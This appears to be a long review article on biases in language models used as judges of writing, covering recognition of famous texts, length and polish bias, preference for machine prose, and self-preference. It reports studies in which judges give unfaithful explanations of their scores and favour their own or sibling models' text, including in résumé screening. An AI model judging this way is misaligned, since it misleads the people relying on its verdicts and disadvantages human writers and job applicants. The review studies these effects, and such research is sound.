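A judge that recognises a passage may be scoring its reputation. Moëll read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each of its 30 verdicts. The model had named the source of four of the five literary texts and two of the five pieces of prestige journalism, but of no text in the lower four tiers. It identified Orwell at once from his essay *Shooting an Elephant* and moved the piece up from journalism to literature.

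The model gave the four literary texts it recognised an average of 9.5 out of 10. It gave 8 to the fifth, a passage from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room* that it did not recognise. A reputation effect could explain the gap, but one unrecognised text is very little evidence, and the model may have scored the passage lower on its merits.

To separate style from fame, Moëll wrote five new passages that imitated the literary authors but used different characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. He points out that most of this gap could reflect a real difference in quality, because an academic's imitation of Woolf is unlikely to be as good as Woolf's own writing. The results for individual authors are mixed. In the first run, the imitation of Baldwin scored the same as the original, which the model had not recognised. This is consistent with reputation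 raising scores. But the imitation of Morrison also scored the same as its original, which the model had recognised.

The damaged passages partly test whether the model was only rewarding fame. If it had been, Moëll argues, the damaged versions should have kept their high scores, and they did not. The argument would be stronger if the damage had left every passage equally recognisable. Changing "124 was spiteful" to "124 was mean" leaves the opening of *Beloved* easy to identify, but the fully damaged version begins "The house was bad", which could come from almost any book. Recognition might therefore have kept scores high for the passages with simpler words but not for the others, which would exaggerate the difference between the effects of vocabulary and structure. Good prose by little-known authors would be a better test, and Moëll recommends using it.

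Recognition matters most in research that compares published literature with new machine prose, as the comparison with New Yorker stories did. A model that recognises the published text can pick the right one without assessing the quality of either. This problem does not arise when a writer has two unpublished drafts, but a model's high score for a famous page is little evidence of how well it would judge those drafts.

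### The reasons a judge gives

Many judges explain their verdicts, but a feature they praise may have little effect on the score. In Moëll's two experiments, DeepSeek-R1 often praised "precise vocabulary" and "word choice" in its reasoning about the best texts, yet the scores fell by less than half a point when he replaced the precise words with common ones.

This fits earlier research on written reasoning in general, which Moëll cites. Turpin and colleagues found that a model's explanation can be plausible and still misdescribe how it reached its answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. Reviews of admired novels often praise precise vocabulary, so a model could easily produce the same praise whatever had influenced its score.

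The evidence for unfaithfulness here is suggestive. Morrison's word choice could have raised the model's score, with the simplified version still scoring nearly as well for other reasons, or the model could have recognised the passage and scored it on that basis. A stricter test would check whether the model still praises the vocabulary after the precise words have been removed. The model's stated reasons matched its scores more closely for voice. It treated voice as a mark of quality, and removing it lowered the scores, though by very different amounts for different authors.

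A long explanation doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 25% longer when it put a text in the wrong tier than when it chose the right one. The model misplaced only six texts in that run, but the difference would make sense if it writes more about difficult texts. A user who takes length as a sign of care could therefore trust the less reliable verdicts more.

Models may also disagree with people about whether a feature is in the text at all. An informal test on a Hugging Face forum, *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, gave several models the same 100 scenes and the same definitions. The human annotator found one feature, a "materialized metaphor", in nine scenes, while Grok found it in none, Gemini in about two, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. No model agreed with the annotator beyond chance. The human count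 is a weak standard because it comes from only one annotator, and the post suggests that the definition was part of the problem. Still, such a wide spread is a reason to doubt a model judge that cites a subtle literary device as the basis for its choice.

A writer who wants to know whether word choice affects a model's score will learn more by changing the words and having the model score the text again than by asking it to explain the first score.

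### Length and polish

Since the first studies of LLM judges, researchers have worried that they favour longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this with 23 chatbot answers that each contained a numbered list. They added a reworded copy of the list to each answer, which made it longer without adding any information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Repeating a list is a crude form of padding, however, and a model that notices it might still favour a story with paragraphs of unnecessary description.

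Length bias is harder to identify in ordinary comparisons, because the longer text may deserve to win. People often prefer longer texts too, as the Reddit voters in LitBench did. A model is biased only if it favours length more than readers do, or still favours it when the extra words add nothing. Several of the tests described earlier therefore discarded pairs with very different lengths, which makes them fairer but leaves the size of the bias in fiction unknown.

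Moëll's experiment is weak evidence that length matters less when a judge scores one short passage at a time. Removing metaphors and sensory details presumably shortened the passages, but it lowered their scores by only about half a point. Length could matter more when the judge compares two texts directly, or when the rubric works as a checklist, since a longer text has more chances to cover each item.

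Polish is harder to define, and the evidence for a bias towards it is mostly indirect. The judges that preferred machine-written paragraphs to professionals' edits may have rewarded a smoothness that the editors had removed, and *LitReview Arena* raises a similar possibility. But neither study varied polish while keeping everything else the same.

Some researchers already try to correct for models' preference for polished prose. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of long stories that a model assembles from random fragments of text, used Claude as a judge. Its prompt, adapted from earlier work, instructed Claude to penalise neat plots and "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose" that feels mechanical, and to prefer striking expression even when it is rough or fragmented. These instructions might offset the preference for polish, but they could also create the opposite bias. Stories made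 from fragments are likely to be rough and fragmented, so the prompt may favour the kind of story the study set out to evaluate. A fair check would compare the judge's verdicts, with and without the instructions, to those of expert readers.

### Which features predict the scores of ordinary stories?

Editing texts by hand is slow, so some researchers measure many texts and look for features that predict their scores. *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 997 very short stories by people recruited online. Each writer had four minutes to write four to six sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Four people had rated every story for creativity. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same stories, then each wrote 1,071 of its own to similar instructions and rated those.

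The team turned each story into a network of words, linking those related in grammar or meaning, and used it to measure how the story connects its ideas. One measure is the average number of links separating two words. A higher average means that the story joins more distant ideas, which one psychological theory treats as the source of creativity. Another measure is the clustering coefficient, which is high when the words linked to a given word are also linked to one another, as they might be in a story that keeps to one topic.

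The team also measured eight emotions, including joy, fear and surprise, by comparing the number of emotional words in a story with the number expected by chance. It then used a machine-learning program to predict the ratings from 13 of its measurements, and SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each contributed to the predictions.

For the stories by people, the network measurements, which describe how a story connects its ideas, were the better predictors of both the human ratings and the two models' ratings. But the models' ratings differed significantly from the human ones, and so did the pattern of features behind them. The models and the people may have preferred different kinds of connection.

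When GPT-3.5 and Claude rated their own stories, emotional features played a greater role than network features. This surprised Haim and colleagues, who had expected coherence and complexity to matter more. The models might apply a different standard to their own writing, but the shift could have a simpler cause. If a model's stories all connect their ideas in much the same way, the network measurements will hardly vary and so cannot predict much, whatever standard the model applies. Emotional words would then be better predictors because they vary more.

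Unlike experiments that change the text, these measurements also cannot show what caused a rating. A story with more fear words may also have a stronger plot, and the judge might be responding to the plot. Claude did not rate GPT-3.5's stories, and GPT-3.5 did not rate Claude's, so the greater role of emotion could reflect how these models respond to machine-written stories in general rather than to their own.

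## Do models prefer model-written prose, and do human readers share that taste?

Chatbots write smooth, tidy prose by default, so a judge that favours polish should often choose machine-written text over a person's. GPT-4o chose the machine's text in more than nine in ten of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, which is a strong hint of this preference. It differs from self-preference because a model could favour all machine-written text equally, including its own. It is a bias only if models choose the machine's text more often than its quality warrants, so researchers need human judgments for comparison.

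### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products in an online shop, the original abstracts of 100 research papers, and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models) then wrote descriptions of the same items. The same models also acted as judges, and each saw the human and machine versions of an item in both orders.

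The team tried to give the two versions the same content. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the shop's text to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list. For the papers, the model read everything except the abstract and had to keep to roughly the abstract's length, because otherwise it wrote two or three times as much. The content was matched least well for the films, because the model received only the title and year. It wrote from memory and may have described different parts of the plot.

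In Laurito and colleagues' 2024 draft, the judges had to recommend one of two products to a client or pick one of two papers for a literature review, rather than say which description was better written. In the later film test, they had to choose which film to recommend for purchase. Both descriptions were of the same item, so a judge that kept picking one version was treating the writing as evidence about the item. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

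The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the difference between how often models choose the machine's text and how often people do. For GPT-4's texts, the gap is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. Position bias may hide part of the preference. If a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the machine's text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the machine's text only 58% of the time overall.

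On papers and films, however, the excess may not reflect a different taste. Suppose that for every paper, 61% of people would pick GPT-4's abstract. A judge that always sided with the majority would pick GPT-4's abstract every time, so it would look biased by this measure even though it shared people's taste and only applied it more consistently. Consistency cannot explain the product results, where people usually chose the human description and the models usually chose the machine's.

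The product result is therefore the study's best evidence that models have a preference people don't share, but it rests on very few people, who could also answer that they had no preference. In the 2024 draft, people chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions in 94 of 322 judgements and answered "no preference" in 42. Excluding the "no preference" answers raises the share of human choices favouring GPT-3.5's descriptions from 29% to 34%, which is still about half the share among models.

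The draft also makes sales language an unlikely explanation. The original prompt asked for product descriptions that would attract buyers, and the results tended to oversell. When the team tried a second prompt without that request, GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 87% of the time, compared with 88% with the original prompt.

All five judges shared this preference, each choosing GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results and did not detect any additional preference among judges for their own model's text.

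### A dispute about style

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether this was bias. The judges were not told who had written each description, so they may have been responding to style rather than authorship. The human texts may also have been less polished, in which case some of the preference would reflect a real difference in quality. Yu suggested repeating the test with texts by expert writers.

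Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that two of the three sets already came largely from experts, since shops often hire professionals to write their listings and researchers put a lot of work into their abstracts. They argued that if machine prose were more effective, the research assistants should have preferred it as strongly as the models did. They accepted that the judges might be reacting to style, but still considered this a flaw, because the style of a description is weak evidence of whether the product is good.

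That answer works well for shopping, but it is weaker when the task is to judge writing, because style is then part of what should be judged. A model that prefers GPT-4's abstract to the original may be right that it is better written, and the research assistants leaned the same way. The experiment therefore shows that these models strongly prefer machine prose, but only the product results suggest that this preference is a mistake. Both sides agreed that the question needed more human judges.

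### Sections of research papers

In Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch*, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, chose between a paper's original section and a machine-written replacement. They chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which one judged.

Those percentages represent 33 and 44 wins out of 52 sections from 13 papers. The team counted a win only when a judge chose the same version in both orders, so the remaining cases include ties and wins for the original. Even the lowest figure is therefore well above what random choice would produce.

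The team then replaced the open question with a rubric. For each paper, a model drafted four to six criteria for the missing section, and a judge scored both versions on each criterion. The model-written section now scored higher every time. In a related test, Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, was both writer and judge. The human sections averaged 3.4 out of 10, and the model's averaged 7.6.

The rubric probably caused much of this. Its instructions asked for the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section "must convey", which produced long checklists of the paper's content. A model that has the rest of the paper can easily satisfy such a checklist by condensing the whole paper into the section. A person writing an introduction leaves most of those details for later sections, and loses points for each one left out. When the team trained the rubrics to favour the human originals,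 the result reversed. The perfect record is better evidence that a plausible-looking rubric can impair a model's judgement than that models always prefer machine prose.

No one compared the pairs to check the assumption that the human originals were better. The team had good reason to expect strong originals, because it chose the 13 papers from a pool of 400 that Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest for writing quality. But if models overrate prose that resembles their own, this selection would have favoured the human papers that resemble it most, giving the originals a better chance than typical human writing. The writing models could also read the finished paper before writing its abstract, an advantage the human authors may not have had, so some of the replacements may really have been better.

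### Experts and a model judge on the same drafts

*LitReview Arena* provides the human comparison that the Meta test lacks, because it included literature reviews written by people as well as by nine AI systems. The researchers recruited 105 people with experience of writing papers about AI and showed them anonymous pairs of reviews on topics they knew. In about 3,000 judgements, these experts ranked the human drafts first for coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. The AI draft won 208 (23%) of the 904 comparisons between an AI and a human draft in which the experts named a winner on usefulness.

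The automated judge, Qwen3-235B, compared 500 of the same pairs and ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten. The researchers expressed both rankings as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three times in four. The human drafts earned 1,669 points from the experts' choices, and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, earned 1,449. When the judge chose, the human drafts earned 310 and GPT-5.2 earned 2,490, a gap so large that a human draft would almost never win.

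The judge ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped. Almost all the disagreement was about where the human drafts belonged. A developer who tested this judge only on machine-written reviews would find it excellent and would not see how badly it misjudges human-written ones.

The experts had an advantage because they could look up the cited papers, while the judge saw only the two drafts. That may explain why the judge missed unsupported claims, but it doesn't explain well why the judge also ranked the human drafts eighth on structure, which anyone can assess from the text alone.

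Other models did better without any special preparation. For overall usefulness, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-235B. These higher correlations do not prove that the two models recognised the human drafts as the best, because a judge that ordered the AI systems perfectly but put the human drafts sixth would still reach 0.82.

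### Do ordinary readers prefer machine prose too?

Most readers are not experts, and many non-experts also seem to like machine-written stories. If so, the models may share a common human taste rather than have one of their own.

The largest study behind this objection is *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, which drew wide press coverage in August 2026. It used three stories by human authors and three that a model had generated from them, according to the newspaper Beijing News (2026). In the main experiment, adults recruited online each read one story. The researchers told half of them, sometimes falsely, that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, again sometimes falsely. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

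Readers rated the machine-written stories higher on both measures. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, but this cannot explain why the machine-written stories scored higher, because both kinds of story carried both labels. Readers also could not have knowingly favoured the machine-written stories. Self-Publishing Advice, a website for authors, reports that they guessed a story's origin no better than chance, as did about 900 others who read two stories each.

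Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the study had 1,682 participants who each read all six stories, but the preprint's abstract reports 1,498 participants who each read one. Other reports also give the figure of 1,682, which probably comes from the published version, but the claim about six stories looks like a misunderstanding of the design.

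The small number of stories limits this result more than the number of readers does. More than a thousand readers are enough to show quite precisely that people preferred these three machine-written stories to these three human ones. But the preference might not hold for other stories, because a single unusually weak human story could account for much of the difference. The model also worked from a human story each time, so it may have borrowed a good plot. Six stories are too few to support the general claim in the headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026).

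An informal poll gave a similar result with better-known writers. In August 2025, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked visitors to rate them and guess which ones an AI had written. The human entries were by Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence himself, who together have sold around 15 million books. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI's stories and could not reliably tell them from the human ones.

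The voters chose to take part, and the format gave the writers little room. Lawrence (2025) points out that his readers like books but not short stories, and that the shorter a story is, the harder it is to tell well. He is sure that people would win every time if the entries were 20,000-word novellas. That is only his prediction, but models' successes with lay readers do come from short texts, which don't require them to sustain a plot or keep a character consistent for long.

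Earlier chatbots fared less well with readers. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, and gave one story to each of 380 readers. The readers found both kinds equally novel and entertaining, but felt less immersed in ChatGPT's. The researchers attributed this difference to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns such as "she" and "my". In a 2024 study described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, readers judged ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as people's but again less engaging.

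Readers once found machine-written stories less engaging than human ones, but by 2026 another group found them more absorbing. The obvious explanation is that models improved, although the studies also used different stories and questions. If better models are the reason, lay readers have only recently come to like machine prose and may still be growing to like it more, so older studies are a poor guide to their current taste.

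### Where experts and lay readers part ways

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared how experts, lay readers and language models rated the creativity of five-sentence stories. Sixty people and 60 language models wrote the stories, which had to include certain words. The lay readers and the models both rated the machine-written stories as more creative than the human ones. The experts' ratings generally agreed with automatic measures, on which the machine-written stories had more complex language but were less novel, surprising and varied than the average human writer's.

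Here the models' judgments matched those of the lay readers rather than the experts, so it would be hard to call them a failing unique to machines. However, five-sentence stories are very short even by the standards of this research, and a story can be creative without being well written.

The trained and general readers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study of literary excerpts differed in the same way. Both groups read the same kind of material without labels, so the difference must come from the readers.

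One likely reason is that machine prose is easy to follow. It tends to state its themes and emotions directly, which helps someone reading quickly for a survey. A trained reader may give less credit for images and endings they have seen many times. Machine-written stories also score low on automatic measures of variety, but this is hard to notice after reading only one or two of them, while an editor who reads hundreds would soon grow tired of the repetition.

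The experts' preference may also be biased. Even in a blind test, an experienced reader can recognise a chatbot's habits, and some experts may mark a text down once they suspect a machine wrote it. This is less of a concern for the literature reviews than for fiction, because the experts were answering practical questions, such as whether the citations supported the claims.

### Error or taste

Whether the models' preference is an error therefore depends on what the text is for and who will read it. It is an error for literature reviews, which are meant to help researchers. The researchers usually agreed about which draft was more useful, and the Qwen judge rated the drafts they liked best near the bottom. It would still be an error if general readers shared the judge's preference, because most of them could not tell whether a review had covered its field.

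For very short fiction, models' preference for machine-written prose looks more like lay taste. A model that chooses the machine's story will often agree with the general public and disagree with writers and editors. This is a mistake if the writer hopes to impress a literary magazine, but perhaps not if the story is for casual readers online. For product descriptions, the models' choices did not match lay taste. The research assistants were ordinary people choosing between ordinary products, and they preferred the human versions. The evidence from research papers is inconclusive because nobody has asked experts to compare the original sections with the replacements.

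Even when models and lay readers share an overall preference, a model is a poor guide to what a particular reader will like. The general readers in the excerpt study hardly agreed with one another on quality, and as a group they preferred machine prose only slightly. A model judge that picks the machine's text nine times in ten exaggerates that preference, and a writer who saw only its verdicts wouldn't learn how many readers preferred the other draft.

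Human writing sometimes wins despite this preference. OpenAI's o3 usually agreed with the experts in choosing the New Yorker stories, and Lu and colleagues' judge favoured human-written film plots on average. Haverals and Martin (2025) found that blind choices between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them split nearly evenly. The New Yorker stories and film plots may have been famous enough for the judge to recognise, or far better than the machine's. An unpublished draft by a competent writer has neither advantage and is the kind of text most likely to lose to a chatbot's version when a model is the judge.

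## Does a model favour its own text over other authors' text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. If Claude compares a writer's draft with versions by Claude and GPT, for example, Claude's version could have an advantage over GPT's that has nothing to do with quality. A text is the judge's "own" if the same model produced it. The judge normally reads the text in a new conversation, with no record of having written it, so it could favour the text without identifying it as its own.

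The conclusions a test can support depend on whose text the judge compares with its own. A judge that picks its own paragraph over a person's may simply prefer any chatbot's prose. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, for example, four other models also preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the shop's. Using an unrelated model's paragraph for the comparison rules out that explanation, but the judge might favour a paragraph by a sibling (a model from the same developer or lineage) just as much as its own. Only a test that includes siblings can separate a preference for the judge's own model from family preference, which covers the whole lineage.

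In all of these comparisons, the judge's own text may also be the better one, so a study needs people or other models to judge the same texts. If a judge picks its own story over a rival's 70% of the time and skilled readers pick it 55% of the time, the study has to explain the difference of 15 percentage points.

### News summaries in 2024

Researchers had already noticed that models used to score chatbots seemed to rate their own output generously. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. The models they tested are now long out of date, but later studies build on their experiment.

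GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (a small open model from Meta) each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each XSUM article comes with a one-sentence summary by a person, and each CNN/DailyMail article comes with a few short highlights. Each model then read an article with two summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. In the preference test, the model had to pick the summary it preferred. In the recognition test, it had to pick the one it had written. Each model did this for every pair in both orders. Its score is the average probability it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

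| Judge | Collection | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The paper reports self-preference in all three models, but on these averages only GPT-4 clearly favoured its own summaries in both collections. Llama 2's scores are weak evidence of which summaries it preferred, because it reversed its choice 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places. GPT-3.5 did so 58% of the time and GPT-4 25%.

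The models also rated each summary alone, from 1 to 5. To compare these ratings with the pairwise results, the team divided a judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for that summary and the rival's. A judge that gave its own summary 4 and the rival's 3 would score 4/7, or 0.57. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 again showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 rated every author's summaries about the same. The models found it harder to recognise their own summaries without a second one to compare. GPT-4 nearly always denied having written a summary, even when it had.

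For the conference version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues had 20 people with humanities degrees compare the quality of the models' summaries. The readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred its own much more strongly. That suggests GPT-4 was biased towards its own summaries, although it might just have sided with the majority of readers more consistently than individual readers did, as the judges of research abstracts might have done. The readers also did not compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones, over which all three models preferred their own most strongly.

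To test whether recognition causes preference, the team trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 articles from one collection, and tested it on the remaining articles. After training on XSUM, its recognition score on that collection rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90, although the training did not involve judging which summary was better. The same training also raised its scores on CNN/DailyMail, to 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference. Llama 2's scores changed less consistently.

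As a control, the team trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. Self-recognition and self-preference still rose or fell together. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the CNN/DailyMail summary with more vowels lowered both scores on that dataset to about 0.17. The team took this as further evidence that the two are linked. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to answer one question about a pair may start giving the same answer to any question about it.

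Finally, the team labelled each summary with its author. GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with true labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so the swap made it favour the summary falsely labelled as its own. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference was strongest, swapping the labels lowered its score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's scores hardly changed in either collection.

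### Résumés by people and by models

Self-preference matters more when the verdict has consequences. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring in which employers use a model to screen applicants and applicants use one to write. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before chatbots were common. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then saw only the original summary and its own, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

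The study measures self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the other text, so a self-preference of 50 points means the judge chose its own text 75% of the time. In the study's latest version (2026), eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, by 26 to 98 points.

Some of that gap could reflect better writing, so the team tried to hold quality fixed. They used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the two summaries in each pair, including length, long words, emotional tone, pronouns and other features of style, as well as how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After adjustment, the gap was 67 to 82 points for six of the models, including GPT-4o (82), Llama 3.3 70B (79) and DeepSeek-V3 (72). It was smaller for Mistral 7B (28) and Llama 3.2 3B (12), and Llama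 3.2 1B showed no gap.

These adjustments can't fully account for quality, because a clear sentence and a vague one may have the same length and tone. The summaries also differed in content. One person's summary mostly expresses a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4-turbo's replacement lists a degree, a second language and high customer-satisfaction ratings. A judge looking for skills and experience has good reason to prefer GPT-4-turbo's version.

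A further test deals with this problem better. The models had to polish the existing summaries without adding or removing any facts. By the study's own formula, the adjusted gap was then about 49 points for GPT-4o and 69 for Llama 3.3 70B. If two versions matched on the measured features of style, GPT-4o would therefore be expected to choose its own about three-quarters of the time. The polished version may still have been better written in other ways. In a separate check on the original set-up, 18 people compared samples of the summaries, and three of the model judges still chose their own versions in pairs where these people preferred the human-written one.

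The results look quite different when models wrote both summaries. The table shows how often a model's summary won when that model was the judge and when the rival model was. The shares are approximate, converted from the study's unadjusted gaps.

| Summary by | Against | Won with its own model judging | Won with the rival judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% |
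| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries more often than DeepSeek did, which is the opposite of what self-preference would produce. The comparisons involving Llama's summaries fit self-preference, but Llama split its choices almost evenly, so it may just have been a less discriminating judge. After the adjustment for style, DeepSeek still favoured its own text by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own by 18 points, and the remaining gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

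When Xu and colleagues instead used people's choices to measure quality, no model showed clear self-preference against another model, but the check was too small to rule out self-preference. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13 points in Llama's favour, with a margin of error from −22 to 47.

The team also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. For each of five candidates, the judge was given two summaries, one written by the candidate and one by the judge's own model, and it picked four of the ten. On average across three judges, a summary by the judge's model was 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than a human-written one, depending on the occupation. The gap was among the largest in sales and accounting and among the smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

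This is good evidence that human-written summaries are at a disadvantage with these judges. It does not show that applicants should use the same chatbot as the employer, because every machine-written summary in the pool came from the judge's own model, and another model's summary might have done just as well. The mixed results between models suggest that most of the advantage came from a general preference for model-written text.

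### Using human ratings to separate quality from bias

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of quality more directly by having people rate every text. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness, conciseness and helpfulness, and the nine models then scored all the answers on the same qualities.

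Subtracting the human score from the judge's score would not be enough, because a lenient judge gives everyone higher marks. The team instead fitted a statistical model to all the scores at once. In simplified form, it is:

judge's score = starting level + β × human score + γ (if the text is the judge's own) + λ (if it is a sibling's)

The starting level varies with the judge's leniency and the quality being rated. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. γ is the self-preference that remains, and λ is the family preference. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the starting level is zero and people give two texts 0.5 each, the judge gives the rival's text 0.40 and its own 0.65.

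GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and neither Mistral model showed much. Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly than others', mainly because it gave itself low marks for faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to the material in the prompt). The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

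The self-preference was small, around 0.02, when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. That is still enough to reverse the order of two strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores could differ by no more than that. A writer comparing two clearly unequal drafts would not notice a difference that small.

The human ratings were noisy, with an average agreement of only 0.28 on a scale interpreted like kappa. If the judge detects a real difference in quality that people miss, the formula counts it as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated models in place of the human ones, and the pattern was similar. Controlling for length changed almost nothing. The study provides limited evidence about prose because its prompts were factual questions, general requests and news articles to summarise, and the team left out very subjective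 requests such as telling a joke.

### Text by sibling models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting how often a judge picks its own family's text can be a badly misleading measure of family preference. The study used four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers to 194 chatbot prompts, covering all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, so the results only cover preference for other models in the same family.

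Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, which distorts the simple count. The Qwen judge looked strongly biased by that count, since its support for Qwen answers was 16 points above its average support for the others, but it would have picked Qwen often even without bias. The Yi judge looked neutral, but it needed some bias to rate Yi's answers level with the rest.

Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The next table shows the share of support that each family's answers received. If the judge reversed its choice when the order of the answers changed, the pair counts as half a win for each side.

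| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families did better when the judge was a model from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. (Llama's difference reflects rounding.) To check whether quality explained this, the team added human verdicts to the analysis, using pairs on which two annotators had agreed. The effect did not shrink, but the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they read.

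The true preference may be larger, because the judges reversed their verdicts on 55% of the pairs and averaging turns those pairs into ties. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average advantage was 21 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. However, the consistent pairs were not a random sample, and a disproportionate number came from the Qwen judge.

Other studies report smaller or less consistent effects. The one closest to creative writing is *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which models judged comments on stories rather than the stories themselves. It compared how much each judge favoured its own model family with how much other judges favoured that family. The biases were small, and Qwen 72B favoured its own family's comments 2.8 points less than the other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference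 towards answers by Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models after removing differences in quality that human raters or unrelated judges had noticed.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that Qwen-based models tended to favour one another. They did so in nine of the 12 pairings, and fair coin flips would give nine or more about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, favoured two of its successors, which inherited much of its training. Models in some families therefore seem to favour their relatives, but a user can't assume that an untested judge does so, or how strongly.

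### The newest judges

Most of these judges date from 2023 and 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

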